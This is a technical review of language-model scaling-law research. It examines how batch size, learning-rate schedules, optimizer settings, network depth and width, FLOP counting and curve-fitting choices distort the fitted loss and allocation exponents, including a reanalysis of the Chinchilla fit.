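
The benefit of learning-rate decay, by contrast, grew with compute, so loss appeared to fall faster as compute increased with decay than without it. A study that keeps the learning rate constant will therefore probably measure a lower loss exponent.

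The first and last curves in the plot, from the reproduced Kaplan setup and the fully tuned one, nearly coincide because two errors in the Kaplan setup have opposite effects on how fast loss seems to fall. The long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small models, which made loss seem to fall faster. Leaving out the output head understated the compute of small models, which made compute seem to grow more than it did and loss seem to fall more slowly. Porian and colleagues suggest that the match may be a coincidence. Both errors raise the allocation exponent, however, so a study can report a reasonable loss exponent and still give bad advice about model size.

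Tuning also made the curve easier to extrapolate. With tuned settings, a saturating power law fitted to the loss had an exponent of about 0.1 after subtracting the irreducible loss. To test the trend, Porian and colleagues trained one model with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell where they expected. They propose that a smooth, predictable loss curve is a sign of good settings. The search for those settings used 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ used by a scaling experiment with a constant learning rate. In hindsight, they could have found similar settings with a fourteenth of the compute by using models of at most 57 million parameters.

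### Do small batches do harm?

According to McCandlish and colleagues' equation, a smaller batch never wastes data. It only slows the run, because it requires more sequential updates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that theories of this kind imply a best batch size of one for a fixed amount of data.

Many experiments disagree. DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study and Porian and colleagues both found an optimal batch size, with higher losses on either side of it. Their predictions of the optimal size differ by less than 60 percent over the range of models that Porian and colleagues trained. In the test with 901 million parameters, the best batch was 1.3 million tokens, and halving it raised the loss by 0.027, even with the best of three learning rates. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns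 the trade-off between time and compute, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final model.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, argue that the penalty for small batches comes from incomplete tuning. The problem is β₂, which sets how many updates the optimizer averages over when it scales its steps. With β₂ at 0.95, the weight of an old gradient in that average halves every 13.5 updates. This is 7 million tokens of text with batches of 524,288 tokens, but only 14,000 tokens with batches of 1,024. They propose keeping this half-life the same in tokens. When the batch size changes from B to B′, the new value should be

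β₂′ = β₂^(B′/B)

A value of 0.95 at a batch of 512 sequences becomes 0.9999 at a batch of one.

They tested the idea on a 30-million-parameter model trained on 600 million tokens, with batches from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. They searched over the learning rate and both of the optimizer's averaging settings at every batch size, and the smallest batch did best. They then repeated an experiment from a 2024 paper by Lechao Xiao, in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. When they adjusted only β₂, using the formula, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

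The evidence from larger models is weaker. At 1.3 billion parameters, a batch size of one performed better than a batch size of 512, but the larger batch used standard settings from the GPT-3 paper without further tuning. At 124 million parameters, where Marek and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both batch sizes, the two performed equally well.

β₂ may not fully explain the optimum that Porian and colleagues found. Starting from 0.95 at their original batch of 256 sequences, the formula gives 0.996 for their smallest model's batch of 20. They tried 0.99 and 0.999, on either side of that value, and still saw an optimum. They suspected that β₂ or some other setting needed more tuning. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, is a plausible candidate. They kept it the same per update, so runs with small batches, which have more updates, had more decay in total.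 Marek and colleagues turned it off for batches of one. *Power Lines* (2025) fits scaling laws for weight decay and batch size together.

With good tuning, loss can change very little across a range of batch sizes. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a test on 10.4 billion training tokens, with the learning rate tuned separately for each batch size. The best losses for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens were within 0.001 of each other, and a batch of 2 million was within 0.004. The best learning rate grew as B^0.56, where B is the batch size. Marek and colleagues found a much weaker dependence, with the best learning rate about tripling as the batch size grew 1,024-fold.

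The paper on hypersphere optimization used batches of 2 million tokens in all its later experiments so that batch size would not affect the scaling results. The test supports that choice only for runs of about 10 billion tokens or more. Shorter runs are likely to have a lower critical batch size, so the same batch could worsen their results.

If small batches are harmless once the other settings suit them, a scaling study could use one small batch size throughout and avoid the distortion. Marek and colleagues also found that small batches tolerate a wider range of learning rates, so imperfect tuning would do less damage. But small batches can slow training, so they recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully used, which on a large cluster can still be many millions of tokens.

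### What the best batch size depends on

In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the critical batch size rises as the loss falls. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied model size and data separately. The critical batch size rose when they trained the same model on more data, but barely changed when they trained a larger model on the same data. The second result conflicts with the Kaplan formula, because a larger model reaches a lower loss. With 20 billion tokens, the refitted Chinchilla equation gives a loss of 2.97 for a model of 100 million parameters and 2.53 for one of a billion. Under the Kaplan formula, that difference would roughly double the critical batch size.

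The two rules agree much better when models and data grow together. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the formula of Zhang and colleagues as

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

If data grows as C^0.5, this is C^0.235, almost the same as the C^0.24 of Kaplan and colleagues.

The best-known rule for the optimal batch size is Step Law, from *Predictable Scale* (2025). Its authors did about 3,700 training runs and fitted two formulas to the best settings for seven model sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and 2 to 100 billion tokens:

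best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

best batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens

Here too, the best batch size depends on the amount of data and not on model size. In the fitted range, the formulas led to losses within 0.1 percent of the best found by exhaustive search. Theory gives some support for an exponent near one half. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of training, the best batch size grows as the square root of training length when momentum (how long the optimizer averages past gradients) stays fixed.

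Romanyukov and colleagues tested Step Law on their models of up to 2 million parameters, with 8 to 537 million tokens of simple children's stories. Its learning rates were too high in all 25 combinations of size and data in their fit, typically by a factor of 4. In their first set of runs, the recommended settings led to losses 3.6 percent above the best ones. The refitted formulas were

best learning rate = 0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238

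best batch size = 0.00036 × D^0.931 tokens

They confirmed that the best batch size does not depend on model size, but found that it grew almost in proportion to the data. For the model with a million parameters, the best number of updates stayed between about 7,000 and 12,000 while the data grew 64-fold. Under Step Law, the best number of updates would have grown sixfold.

The cause of the steeper exponent is unclear. The text, the tokenizer and the warmup all differed from the original, and each setting had only one run. β₂ was fixed at 0.95, even though the best batches were as small as about 1,000 tokens. If Marek and colleagues are right, small batches would have done better with a much higher β₂, so the fitted optimum may partly reflect the choice of 0.95.

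The next table shows what each rule implies at 20 tokens per parameter for three of the models that Porian and colleagues trained. The last column extends the small-model formula only where it applies.

| Training tokens | Critical, Zhang and colleagues | Best, Step Law | Best, Porian and colleagues | Best, Romanyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 million | 134,000 | 22,000 | 41,000 | 10,000 |
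| 2.2 billion | 560,000 | 124,000 | 328,000 | |
| 18 billion | 1.5 million | 417,000 | 1.3 million | |

Step Law's first entry is an extrapolation, since its data starts at 2 billion tokens. At 18 billion tokens, its batch size is still less than a third of Porian and colleagues'. In their test with the 901-million-parameter model, cutting the batch to a quarter of the best size without changing the learning rate raised the loss by 0.107. Each rule may work well only with the optimizer settings of the study that produced it.

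These disagreements affect how to read a published exponent. Ferbach and colleagues used batches of 65,536 tokens for every model, from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Under Step Law, the best batch is about 76,000 tokens for their smallest run and 766,000 for their largest. If using too small a batch raises the loss, their larger models were at a disadvantage, and the loss exponents of 0.043 to 0.048 (without subtracting irreducible loss) are somewhat too low. The exponents need no correction if small batches are harmless when well tuned.

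### How developers use the rules

Searching for the best settings at full scale takes too much compute, so developers fit a rule to small models and extrapolate. The simplest approach is to stay below the critical batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses the formula of Zhang and colleagues to set the batch size for runs of 1 to 152 billion tokens, with a 20 percent safety margin and rounding down to a power of two. The resulting batches range from about 262,000 tokens for the shortest runs to about 2.1 million for the longest.

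Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller method. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 23.4 billion parameters per token. Before training it, the company trained a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and set the peak learning rate of each by

learning rate = constant × N^(−x) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

A similar formula sets the weight decay, with the exponents of D and B doubled. Reflection AI took the exponents for D and B from earlier work, though its own tests also supported the −0.32 exponent. It estimated the remaining constants and the exponents for N from searches on the smaller models.

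Those searches needed only one dimension. In the company's simplified theory, the parameters settle at a typical size that depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the square root of the weight decay. Multiplying the learning rate by a factor and the weight decay by the square of that factor leaves this size unchanged. A larger factor makes each update larger relative to the parameters. The company tried six factors, from 0.5 to 1.41, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best one. Changing the typical size of the parameters afterward made little difference.

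Fixing the exponent for D in advance was important because every model in the series had the same number of tokens per parameter. If D is always the same multiple of N, then N^(−x) × D^(−0.32) is just a constant times N^(−x−0.32), and we can't tell from these runs how much of the trend comes from N and how much from D. Separating the two requires runs that vary only D.

The Beam formula also seems to contradict Step Law, in which the best learning rate rises with D. Part of the difference is that Step Law gives the learning rate for the best batch size, which also grows with D. If the batch size grows as D^0.571, the learning rate in the Beam formula changes as D^(−0.03), which is almost constant but still far from Step Law's D^0.307. The optimizers and weight-decay schedules also differ.

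Beam's final loss matched the company's prediction, after a series of runs spanning four orders of magnitude in compute. This is good evidence that the whole procedure extrapolates well, but weaker evidence that every model had its best settings, because a small penalty from imperfect settings would become part of the fitted curve if it changed smoothly with scale. The report's value for β₂, 0.857375, is exactly 0.95³, which matches Marek and colleagues' formula for tripling the batch size.

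Rules from different developers can give considerably different learning rates for the same batch size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares its rule with the one for another model, Laguna. For a batch of 33 million tokens, Laguna's rule gives a learning rate of 0.00016, or roughly 0.00032 after adjusting for its different decay schedule, while the new rule gives 0.00051. The new rule also depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss and on the form of the equation. *Predictable Scale* reports that the best peak learning rate looks lower when the rate decays only to a tenth of its peak instead of to a small fixed value.

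### Tuning at a single ratio

Many rules for setting batch size and learning rate come from runs at a single number of tokens per parameter, usually 20, but an IsoFLOP curve compares models at many ratios. Suppose a study tunes a model at 20 tokens per parameter and keeps those settings at 100. According to Step Law, five times the data calls for a batch 2.5 times larger and a learning rate 1.6 times higher. If the study keeps them at 4 tokens per parameter, Step Law implies that both are too high by the same factors.

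Models far from the tuned ratio therefore finish with higher losses than they would if their settings were tuned for them, which makes the IsoFLOP curve steeper on both sides and moves its lowest point towards 20 tokens per parameter. If this happens at every budget, it also shifts the allocation exponent towards 0.50, because that is the exponent when the best ratio is the same at every budget. A study could then appear to confirm the Chinchilla rule partly because it used the rule to choose its settings.

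Imperfect tuning probably had little effect on the allocation exponent that Porian and colleagues measured. For models above 15 million parameters trained on more than 10 tokens per parameter, their settings came within 0.01 nats of the best loss they could estimate. The gap was larger for smaller models and lower ratios. Their tuning runs stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, so for ratios of 20 to 30 they assumed that the gap grew as it did below 20. They argued that models trained on more data had less to gain from tuning because the original settings already gave them enough updates.

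## Do depth and width matter, and does it depend on how cost is measured?

Networks with the same number of parameters can have very different shapes. A transformer with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding, and so does one with 12 layers of width 3,200. Researchers describe the shape by the aspect ratio, the width divided by the number of layers, which is 33 for the first network and 267 for the second.

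A scaling law that uses only N assumes either that shape doesn't matter or that all the models follow one path through width and depth. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) plotted models from industry and from earlier scaling studies, and most did lie close to one path, a line of fixed aspect ratio (width divided by depth). Newer models can have similar shapes. Kimi K3 has 93 layers of width 7,168, a ratio of 77 (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026).

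A poor model shape at one end of a study's range distorts the loss exponent, just as a poor batch size does. Suppose loss falls as C^(−0.050) for well-shaped models, but the smallest models are shaped poorly enough to raise their loss by 3 percent. Over a thousandfold range of compute, loss would then appear to fall as C^(−0.054).

### The case that shape hardly matters

Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters outside the embedding fixed and varied one feature at a time: the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism in each layer), the size of each layer's feed-forward part, or the depth, with the width adjusted to compensate. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only models with fewer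 than two layers or extreme shapes departed clearly from the trend.

Making up a 3 percent difference in loss takes about 1.8 times the compute when the loss exponent is 0.050. "Shape hardly matters" is therefore a fair summary for someone predicting the loss, but not for someone paying for the training run. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, credit Kaplan and colleagues with popularizing an aspect ratio of about 100.

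### The Gemstones models

McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, covering 11 widths (256 to 3,072) and 18 depths (3 to 80 layers). Each model processed 350 billion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant after warmup, so checkpoints saved every 2 billion tokens gave usable losses for many training lengths. Three model shapes had about 1 billion parameters: 36 layers of width 1,280, 18 of width 1,792, and 8 of width 2,560.

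Deep models tended to reach a given loss with the fewest FLOPs and wide models with the fewest GPU-hours, so the best shape depended on how compute was measured. Among the three models near 1 billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy also rose with depth at roughly equal FLOPs. But depth helped only up to a point. The least efficient shapes were very deep and narrow, and they needed about 50 percent more FLOPs and over 200 percent more GPU-hours than the best ones to reach the same loss.

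Training problems may have affected both the deepest and the widest models. McLeish and colleagues set the learning rate in proportion to 1/(width × √depth), a rule they had checked in short runs on four extreme shapes. Some of the widest models became unstable after 50 billion tokens and had to be restarted with more cautious settings. Dey and colleagues argue that the same rule put the deep models at a disadvantage. If so, depth has a larger advantage per FLOP than the Gemstones runs suggest. The instability of the widest models could have had the opposite effect, making depth's advantage look larger than it is.

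### Why wide models finish sooner

A FLOP count does not measure whether operations can run at the same time. The layers of a transformer must run one after another, but the multiplications within a layer can run in parallel. A wide, shallow network therefore keeps a GPU busier than a deep, narrow one that does the same number of operations.

The way McLeish and colleagues divided the work among GPUs probably added to the gap. They used data parallelism, which gives different GPUs different text, and tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs. Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange results in every layer, so deeper models need more exchanges, and narrower layers leave less computation between exchanges. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU its own group of layers, could suit deep models better, but they didn't use it. They trained only on AMD's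 MI250X and warn that their ranking by GPU-hours may not hold on other hardware. A developer with different hardware can run each shape for a few steps, measure the time per step and recalculate the ranking.

Deeper models need more computing resources on Nvidia chips as well as AMD ones. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured forward passes on Nvidia A100 GPUs for models with about 400 million parameters. Going from 16 layers to 70 raised the compute for a text of 4,096 tokens from 3.0 to 4.4 trillion FLOPs. GPU-hours rose sharply for the deepest models, partly because they used the hardware less efficiently.

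Switching from FLOPs to GPU-hours can change the loss exponent as well as the best shape. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, points out that small models with small batches reach only a fraction of a GPU's peak speed. Suppose the smallest runs in a study reach 10 percent of the peak and the largest reach 40 percent. A thousandfold increase in FLOPs then takes only 250 times the GPU-hours, and a loss exponent of 0.050 in FLOPs becomes 0.063 in GPU-hours.

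Developers who serve a model to users also care about latency, the time a user waits for an answer. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that it grows in proportion to the number of layers, and that models of the same size can differ by a factor of 3.5. They added the aspect ratio R to the Chinchilla equation:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + εR^γ)

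In their tests on larger models, this cut the mean squared error of the predicted losses from 0.0033 to 0.0006. The new factor can only rise or only fall as R grows, so the equation can't have a best shape between the extremes. The factor also multiplies E, which would make the irreducible loss depend on the network's shape. The equation is best treated as a description of the shapes Bian and colleagues tested.

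### Where 6ND goes wrong

Even the FLOP count depends on how researchers treat shape. The formula C = 6ND leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens. One comparison takes a number of operations proportional to the width, every layer repeats the comparisons, and a longer context means more of them. So

attention FLOPs per token ∝ depth × width × context length

The number of parameters in the layers grows as depth × (width)². Halving the width while keeping N the same therefore quadruples the depth and doubles the attention term.

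Kaplan and colleagues left this term out because it is small when the width is much greater than a twelfth of the context length, which was about 85 for their context of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, though, the term would add 11 percent to the compute of a model they trained with 207 layers of width 768, and only 2 percent to that of the 6-layer model.

McLeish and colleagues wrote a fuller counting function. Here is what it gives for two of their models at their context length of 2,048 tokens:

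| | 36 layers, width 1,280 | 8 layers, width 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.01 billion | 1.04 billion |
| Depth × width | 46,080 | 20,480 |
| FLOPs per token, 6N | 6.08 billion | 6.26 billion |
| FLOPs per token, comparing tokens | 1.00 billion | 0.44 billion |
| FLOPs per token, full count | 6.70 billion | 5.94 billion |

The attention term is 2.25 times larger for the deep model. The wide model has twice as many embedding parameters, which the 6N formula counts although they use almost no compute. The formula therefore implies that the deep model uses 3 percent less compute per token, when it actually uses 13 percent more. At a loss exponent of 0.050, an error of that size in the comparison corresponds to about 0.02 nats at a loss of 2.5, which is at least as large as some of the differences that researchers report between shapes.

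DeepSeek's 2024 scaling study avoided part of the problem by replacing N with non-embedding FLOPs per token, which include attention, and multiplying by the number of tokens to get compute. But this measure leaves out the output head, which is larger in wide models. Without the head, the deep model in the table would appear to use 22 percent more compute than the wide one, compared with 13 percent when the head is included.

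An earlier study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, shows that the way parameters are counted can create an apparent difference between depth and width. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks to play simple video games and increased either width or depth. The best model size for a given amount of compute seemed much smaller when they scaled depth. They traced this to having left the final layer out of the parameter count in the depth experiments. That layer would have made up 16 to 90 percent of the parameters but at most 2 percent of the FLOPs. When they measured model size in FLOPs per forward pass, the two sets of results became much more similar.

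### The Depth Delusion

Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that developers make transformers too deep. They trained 30 models with 27 million to about 7 billion parameters and concluded that, with compute C, the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth only as C^0.12. Beyond a critical depth, they say, extra layers raise the loss because the gradient weakens as it passes back through the network and the earliest layers barely learn. They estimate that GPT-3, with 96 layers, is about four times too deep.

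Their larger runs give the claim its best support. At each size they compared models with roughly the same number of parameters, and the deepest one did worst:

| Size | Depths tested | Best shape | Best aspect ratio | Best loss | Loss of deepest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12, 24, 48, 64, 80 | 24 layers, width 1,792 | 75 | 2.821 | 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16, 24, 40, 56, 72 | 40 layers, width 2,432 | 61 | 2.519 | 2.681 |
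| 7 billion | 32, 64 | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 128 | 2.298 | 2.417 |

These results mostly support current practice. GPT-3 has an aspect ratio of 128, the same as the better of the two 7-billion-parameter models. Fahim and Karim recommend never using more than about 2.5 × ln(width) layers. For a width of 2,432 that allows 19 layers, but their best model of that width had 40. From 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, the best depth grew by two thirds while the width grew by about a third. This is the opposite of what they claim, although they tested too few shapes to settle the matter.

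Fahim and Karim derived the exponents 0.34 and 0.12 from an equation, not from these runs. Below the critical depth, loss in that equation depends only on N and the number of tokens, so it can't show that one shape is better than another with the same N. When I put their stated constants into their final formulas, I get 0.28 for both exponents.

If width grew as C^0.34 and depth as C^0.12, N would grow as C^0.80, a higher allocation exponent than Kaplan and colleagues' corrected 0.73.

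The training setup leaves other explanations open. Fahim and Karim trained every model with the same peak learning rate, which they had compared with alternatives only at 16 layers, and they trained each shape only once. The paper also mentions budgets of up to 140 billion tokens, but multiplying the logged steps by the stated batch size gives only 17.6 billion tokens for each of the 7-billion-parameter models. Batches eight times larger than stated would account for the difference. Their fitted equation is typically off by 0.113 nats, almost as much as the 0.119-nat difference in loss between the two largest models.

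The evidence that adding layers can raise the loss, even though it adds parameters, is weaker still. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. Each depth was run only once, so the rise and partial recovery could easily come from noise or poor settings. The baseline models in *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) had the same width and were trained on 30 billion tokens. Their loss fell with every doubling of depth, from 3.473 with 8 layers to 3.322 with 16, 3.179 with 32 and 3.056 with 64.

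### Depth with better settings

Dey and colleagues tested how much of the penalty for depth comes from unsuitable settings. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes to the next layer. Their method, CompleteP, divides each layer's contribution by a factor proportional to the number of layers, and adjusts the learning rate, weight decay and other settings to match. They compared it with µP, which adjusts settings for width but not for depth. These are the losses of models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding and output head:

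| Method | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Penalty for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

CompleteP removed about half the penalty and made the choice of shape less critical. The aspect ratio could fall to 11.8 before the loss rose more than 1 percent above the best value, compared with 38.7 under µP. A study that tunes its settings on shallow models and reuses them on deep ones will therefore make depth look worse than it is. Even with CompleteP, though, the extremely deep model had a higher loss than the best shape.

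Wang and colleagues found that the effect of depth and width also depends on how the layers connect. They compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters, tuning the learning rate for each shape. With the standard design, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. The direction agrees with Fahim and Karim's result, but the increase is small.

Two newer designs showed the opposite trend. Full attention residuals let each layer draw on a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and their loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718 over the same depths. Loss with hyper-connections, which keep several running totals instead of one, fell from 2.729 to 2.699. Both kept improving up to 70 layers. The deeper models used more compute, about 7 percent more at 32 layers than at 16, counting attention and the output head. At a loss exponent of 0.050, that extra compute would lower loss by about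 0.01 nats, roughly a third of either improvement.

Wang and colleagues tested whether later layers had different functions by swapping pairs of layers in the trained 32-layer models. In the last three quarters of the standard network, only about 8 percent of swaps raised the loss by more than 15 percent. The share of swaps that did so was 46 percent with full attention residuals and 35 percent with hyper-connections. Many later layers in the standard design seem nearly interchangeable, which would explain why adding more of them helps so little.

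The benefits may not carry over to versions that use fewer resources. Kimi K3 uses a form of attention residuals that groups layers into blocks, and in Wang and colleagues' tests this form performed best at 20 layers and worse with more. Hyper-connections also gave no clear improvement with depth at 1.6 billion parameters, possibly because they needed more careful tuning.

### Should the aspect ratio change with size?

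Fahim and Karim's exponents are unreliable, but width may still need to grow faster than depth. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, the best shape went from 16 layers of width 512 at 50 million parameters to 32 layers of width 1,984 at 1.5 billion, so the best ratio of width to depth rose from 32 to 62. In the particle-physics study, the best ratio grew roughly as √N. If the same held for language models, the ratio in a study that varied only width would be off by about the same factor at every size, and the measured exponent could still be right.

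*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by splitting the part of the loss due to model size into one term for width and one for depth:

loss from model size = a/width + b/depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers an explanation for the second term. If most layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the remaining loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Minimizing the sum with depth × (width)² held fixed gives

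width/depth = a/(2b)

The best aspect ratio is then the same at every size, and this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3).

It is hard to tell from existing experiments which view is right, because the loss changes so little near the best shape. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that earlier theory could not show that a fixed aspect ratio makes the best use of compute. For very large models, the two views lead to very different shapes. With a fixed ratio of 100, a model of a trillion parameters would have about 200 layers of width 20,000. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) cites a 2020 projection by Levine and colleagues of about 95 layers of width 30,000 for the same size. The comparisons by McLeish, Dey and Wang and their colleagues stop at about 2 billion parameters, a five-hundredth of that size.

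## How much does the answer change with the runs chosen and the fitting method?

Different analyses of the same trained models can change the allocation exponent by several tenths. McLeish and colleagues showed this by fitting scaling laws to different parts of the training records of the Gemstones, their 22 models of varied depth and width. They used Approach 1, which draws a line through the best model sizes along the lower edge of the loss curves, and Approach 3, which fits the Chinchilla equation to all the losses together.

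Approach 1 needed a change first. Hoffmann and colleagues had divided compute into narrow bins and kept the best run in each. Many Gemstones have unusual shapes and are never the best choice at any budget, so the winner of a bin can still lie well above the true lower edge. McLeish and colleagues instead drew a convex hull, a taut boundary stretched beneath all the points, and fitted their line only to the runs that touch it. These are the allocation exponents they got, with the embedding counted in N:

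| Data used | Approach 1 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All main runs, up to 350 billion tokens | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Main runs, up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Main runs, beyond 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Runs with half the learning rate, up to 100 billion tokens | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Runs with a cooldown, 11 to 110 billion tokens | 0.597 | 0.699 |

With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 24 times larger at an exponent of 0.458 and about 250 times larger at 0.799. The high value probably comes from a lack of short runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 120 billion tokens would suit a model with 6 billion parameters, three times the size of the largest Gemstone, so by then every Gemstone has had more text than is best for its size. The lowest loss at each compute budget then tends to come from the largest model that the budget can train on 120 billion tokens.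 Because this minimum stays fixed, nearly all extra compute goes into model size, which pushes the exponent towards 1. The exponent reached 0.967 when McLeish and colleagues left the embedding out of N.

Very long runs can also lower the exponent. The study's largest model has 2 billion parameters, and at high budgets it has the lowest loss only because there is no larger model to compare. The apparent best size therefore stops growing while compute keeps rising. This may be why the exponent falls from 0.499 to 0.458 when the data includes runs beyond 100 billion tokens.

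McLeish and colleagues compared the last two rows with the full data, which gives differences of 0.055 for the learning rate and 0.139 for the cooldown. But the runs in those two rows stopped at about 100 billion tokens, so the second row is a fairer baseline. Against it, halving the learning rate changes the Approach 1 exponent by only 0.014, and adding a cooldown changes it by 0.098. The cooldown effect is uncertain, because the cooldown runs had a data point only every 10 billion tokens instead of every 2 billion, and some of the widest models had different settings.

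Approach 3 is much steadier across these subsets, but that doesn't make it more accurate. On the full data, its exponent is 0.24 higher than Approach 1's, which is about the same as the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies. When McLeish and colleagues left out one model at a time, Approach 1 was steadier.

An equation can predict losses closely and still give a poor allocation exponent, because loss changes little near the best model size. When fitted to models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, Approach 3 predicted the losses of the larger ones late in training with an average error of 0.63 percent, but that accuracy doesn't establish that its exponent is right.

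The Gemstones study also tested whether the choice of runs could explain why its result differed from Chinchilla's. It picked five Gemstones that resembled Chinchilla models in size and aspect ratio, kept only checkpoints with nearly the same token counts, and fitted Approach 3 to both matched sets. The exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612 for the Chinchilla data and fell from 0.697 to 0.632 for the Gemstones. The gap between the two studies shrank from 0.18 to 0.02 without any new training.

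The agreement shows that five models can be too few, although a 2024 guide by Choshen, Zhang and Andreas gives five as its rule of thumb. But 0.6 could still be wrong, since the selection could distort both sets in the same way.

### Refitting three datasets

Li and colleagues varied more parts of the analysis. They refitted the recovered Chinchilla data, the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They show the results mainly as plotted lines, which allow only a rough ranking of the effects.

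The range of runs had one of the clearest effects. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted best ratio above 10²² FLOPs was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A researcher with either subset would have found a best ratio within the range already tested. Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters also shifted the best ratio considerably.

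The learning rate mattered about as much. Li and colleagues first chose the best learning rate for each combination of model size and data. When they repeated the fit with a single rate for all models, the results varied dramatically with the rate chosen. The rate that suited the 1-billion-parameter models gave the smallest fitting error, while the rate that suited the 12-million-parameter models gave the closest match to the Chinchilla law. So neither a close fit nor agreement with Chinchilla is good evidence that a study tuned its models well. Fitting to the runs at every learning rate gave almost the same law as fitting only to those at the best rates.

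The choice of equation also made a large difference. Forcing α and β to be equal brought the fits to all three datasets close to the Chinchilla law, while separate exponents did so only for the runs of Porian and colleagues. The closer match is partly automatic, because β/(α+β) is always one half when α = β. Oddly, separate exponents did not give a close match on Chinchilla's own data, from which Besiroglu and colleagues got a ratio of 0.51. Li and colleagues list 245 data points, so they may have kept the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues left out.

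The effects of the other choices were less consistent:

- **Mid-training checkpoints.** Adding them often moved the fit towards the Chinchilla law and sometimes made it steadier, but this depended on the other choices. Li and colleagues also tried dropping the first 10, 20 or 50 percent of training.
- **Measure of misfit.** They compared squared error, absolute error and two versions of the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. The results differed less than for most other choices, but still gave a wide range of best model sizes, with no predictable pattern.
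- **Search algorithm.** Many algorithms found similar constants. The ones that didn't had nothing obvious in common.

The starting values of the search had little effect on the fitted law for one dataset and a large effect for another. The five constants in Approach 3 cannot be solved for directly, so an algorithm starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points. On the runs of Porian and colleagues, four of the five ways of choosing starting points led to nearly the same law. On Li and colleagues' own models, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's, and a search from only the most promising point gave the closest. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that started from the published constants ended almost where it began, even though the full grid found a better fit.

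### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

The original Chinchilla search also ended too close to where it started. Besiroglu and colleagues found this without the original data, using a figure in which each dot's position gives a run's compute and model size and its color gives the loss. The file stored the figure as vector graphics, so they could extract every dot's coordinates and color. The color scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of the losses to about 0.01.

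| Constant | Published, before rounding | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The first sign of a problem was the narrow 80 percent confidence interval that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the allocation exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval, based on 240 runs, was about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. An interval as narrow as the published one would therefore need about 600,000 runs (50² × 240), but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

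A lead Chinchilla author later explained that this happened because the search had minimized the average error per run instead of the total. The average is hundreds of times smaller, so improvements in it were small enough to make the algorithm stop early. The team had estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the runs, and those searches stopped early too. They all ended near their starting values, which made the result look extremely precise.

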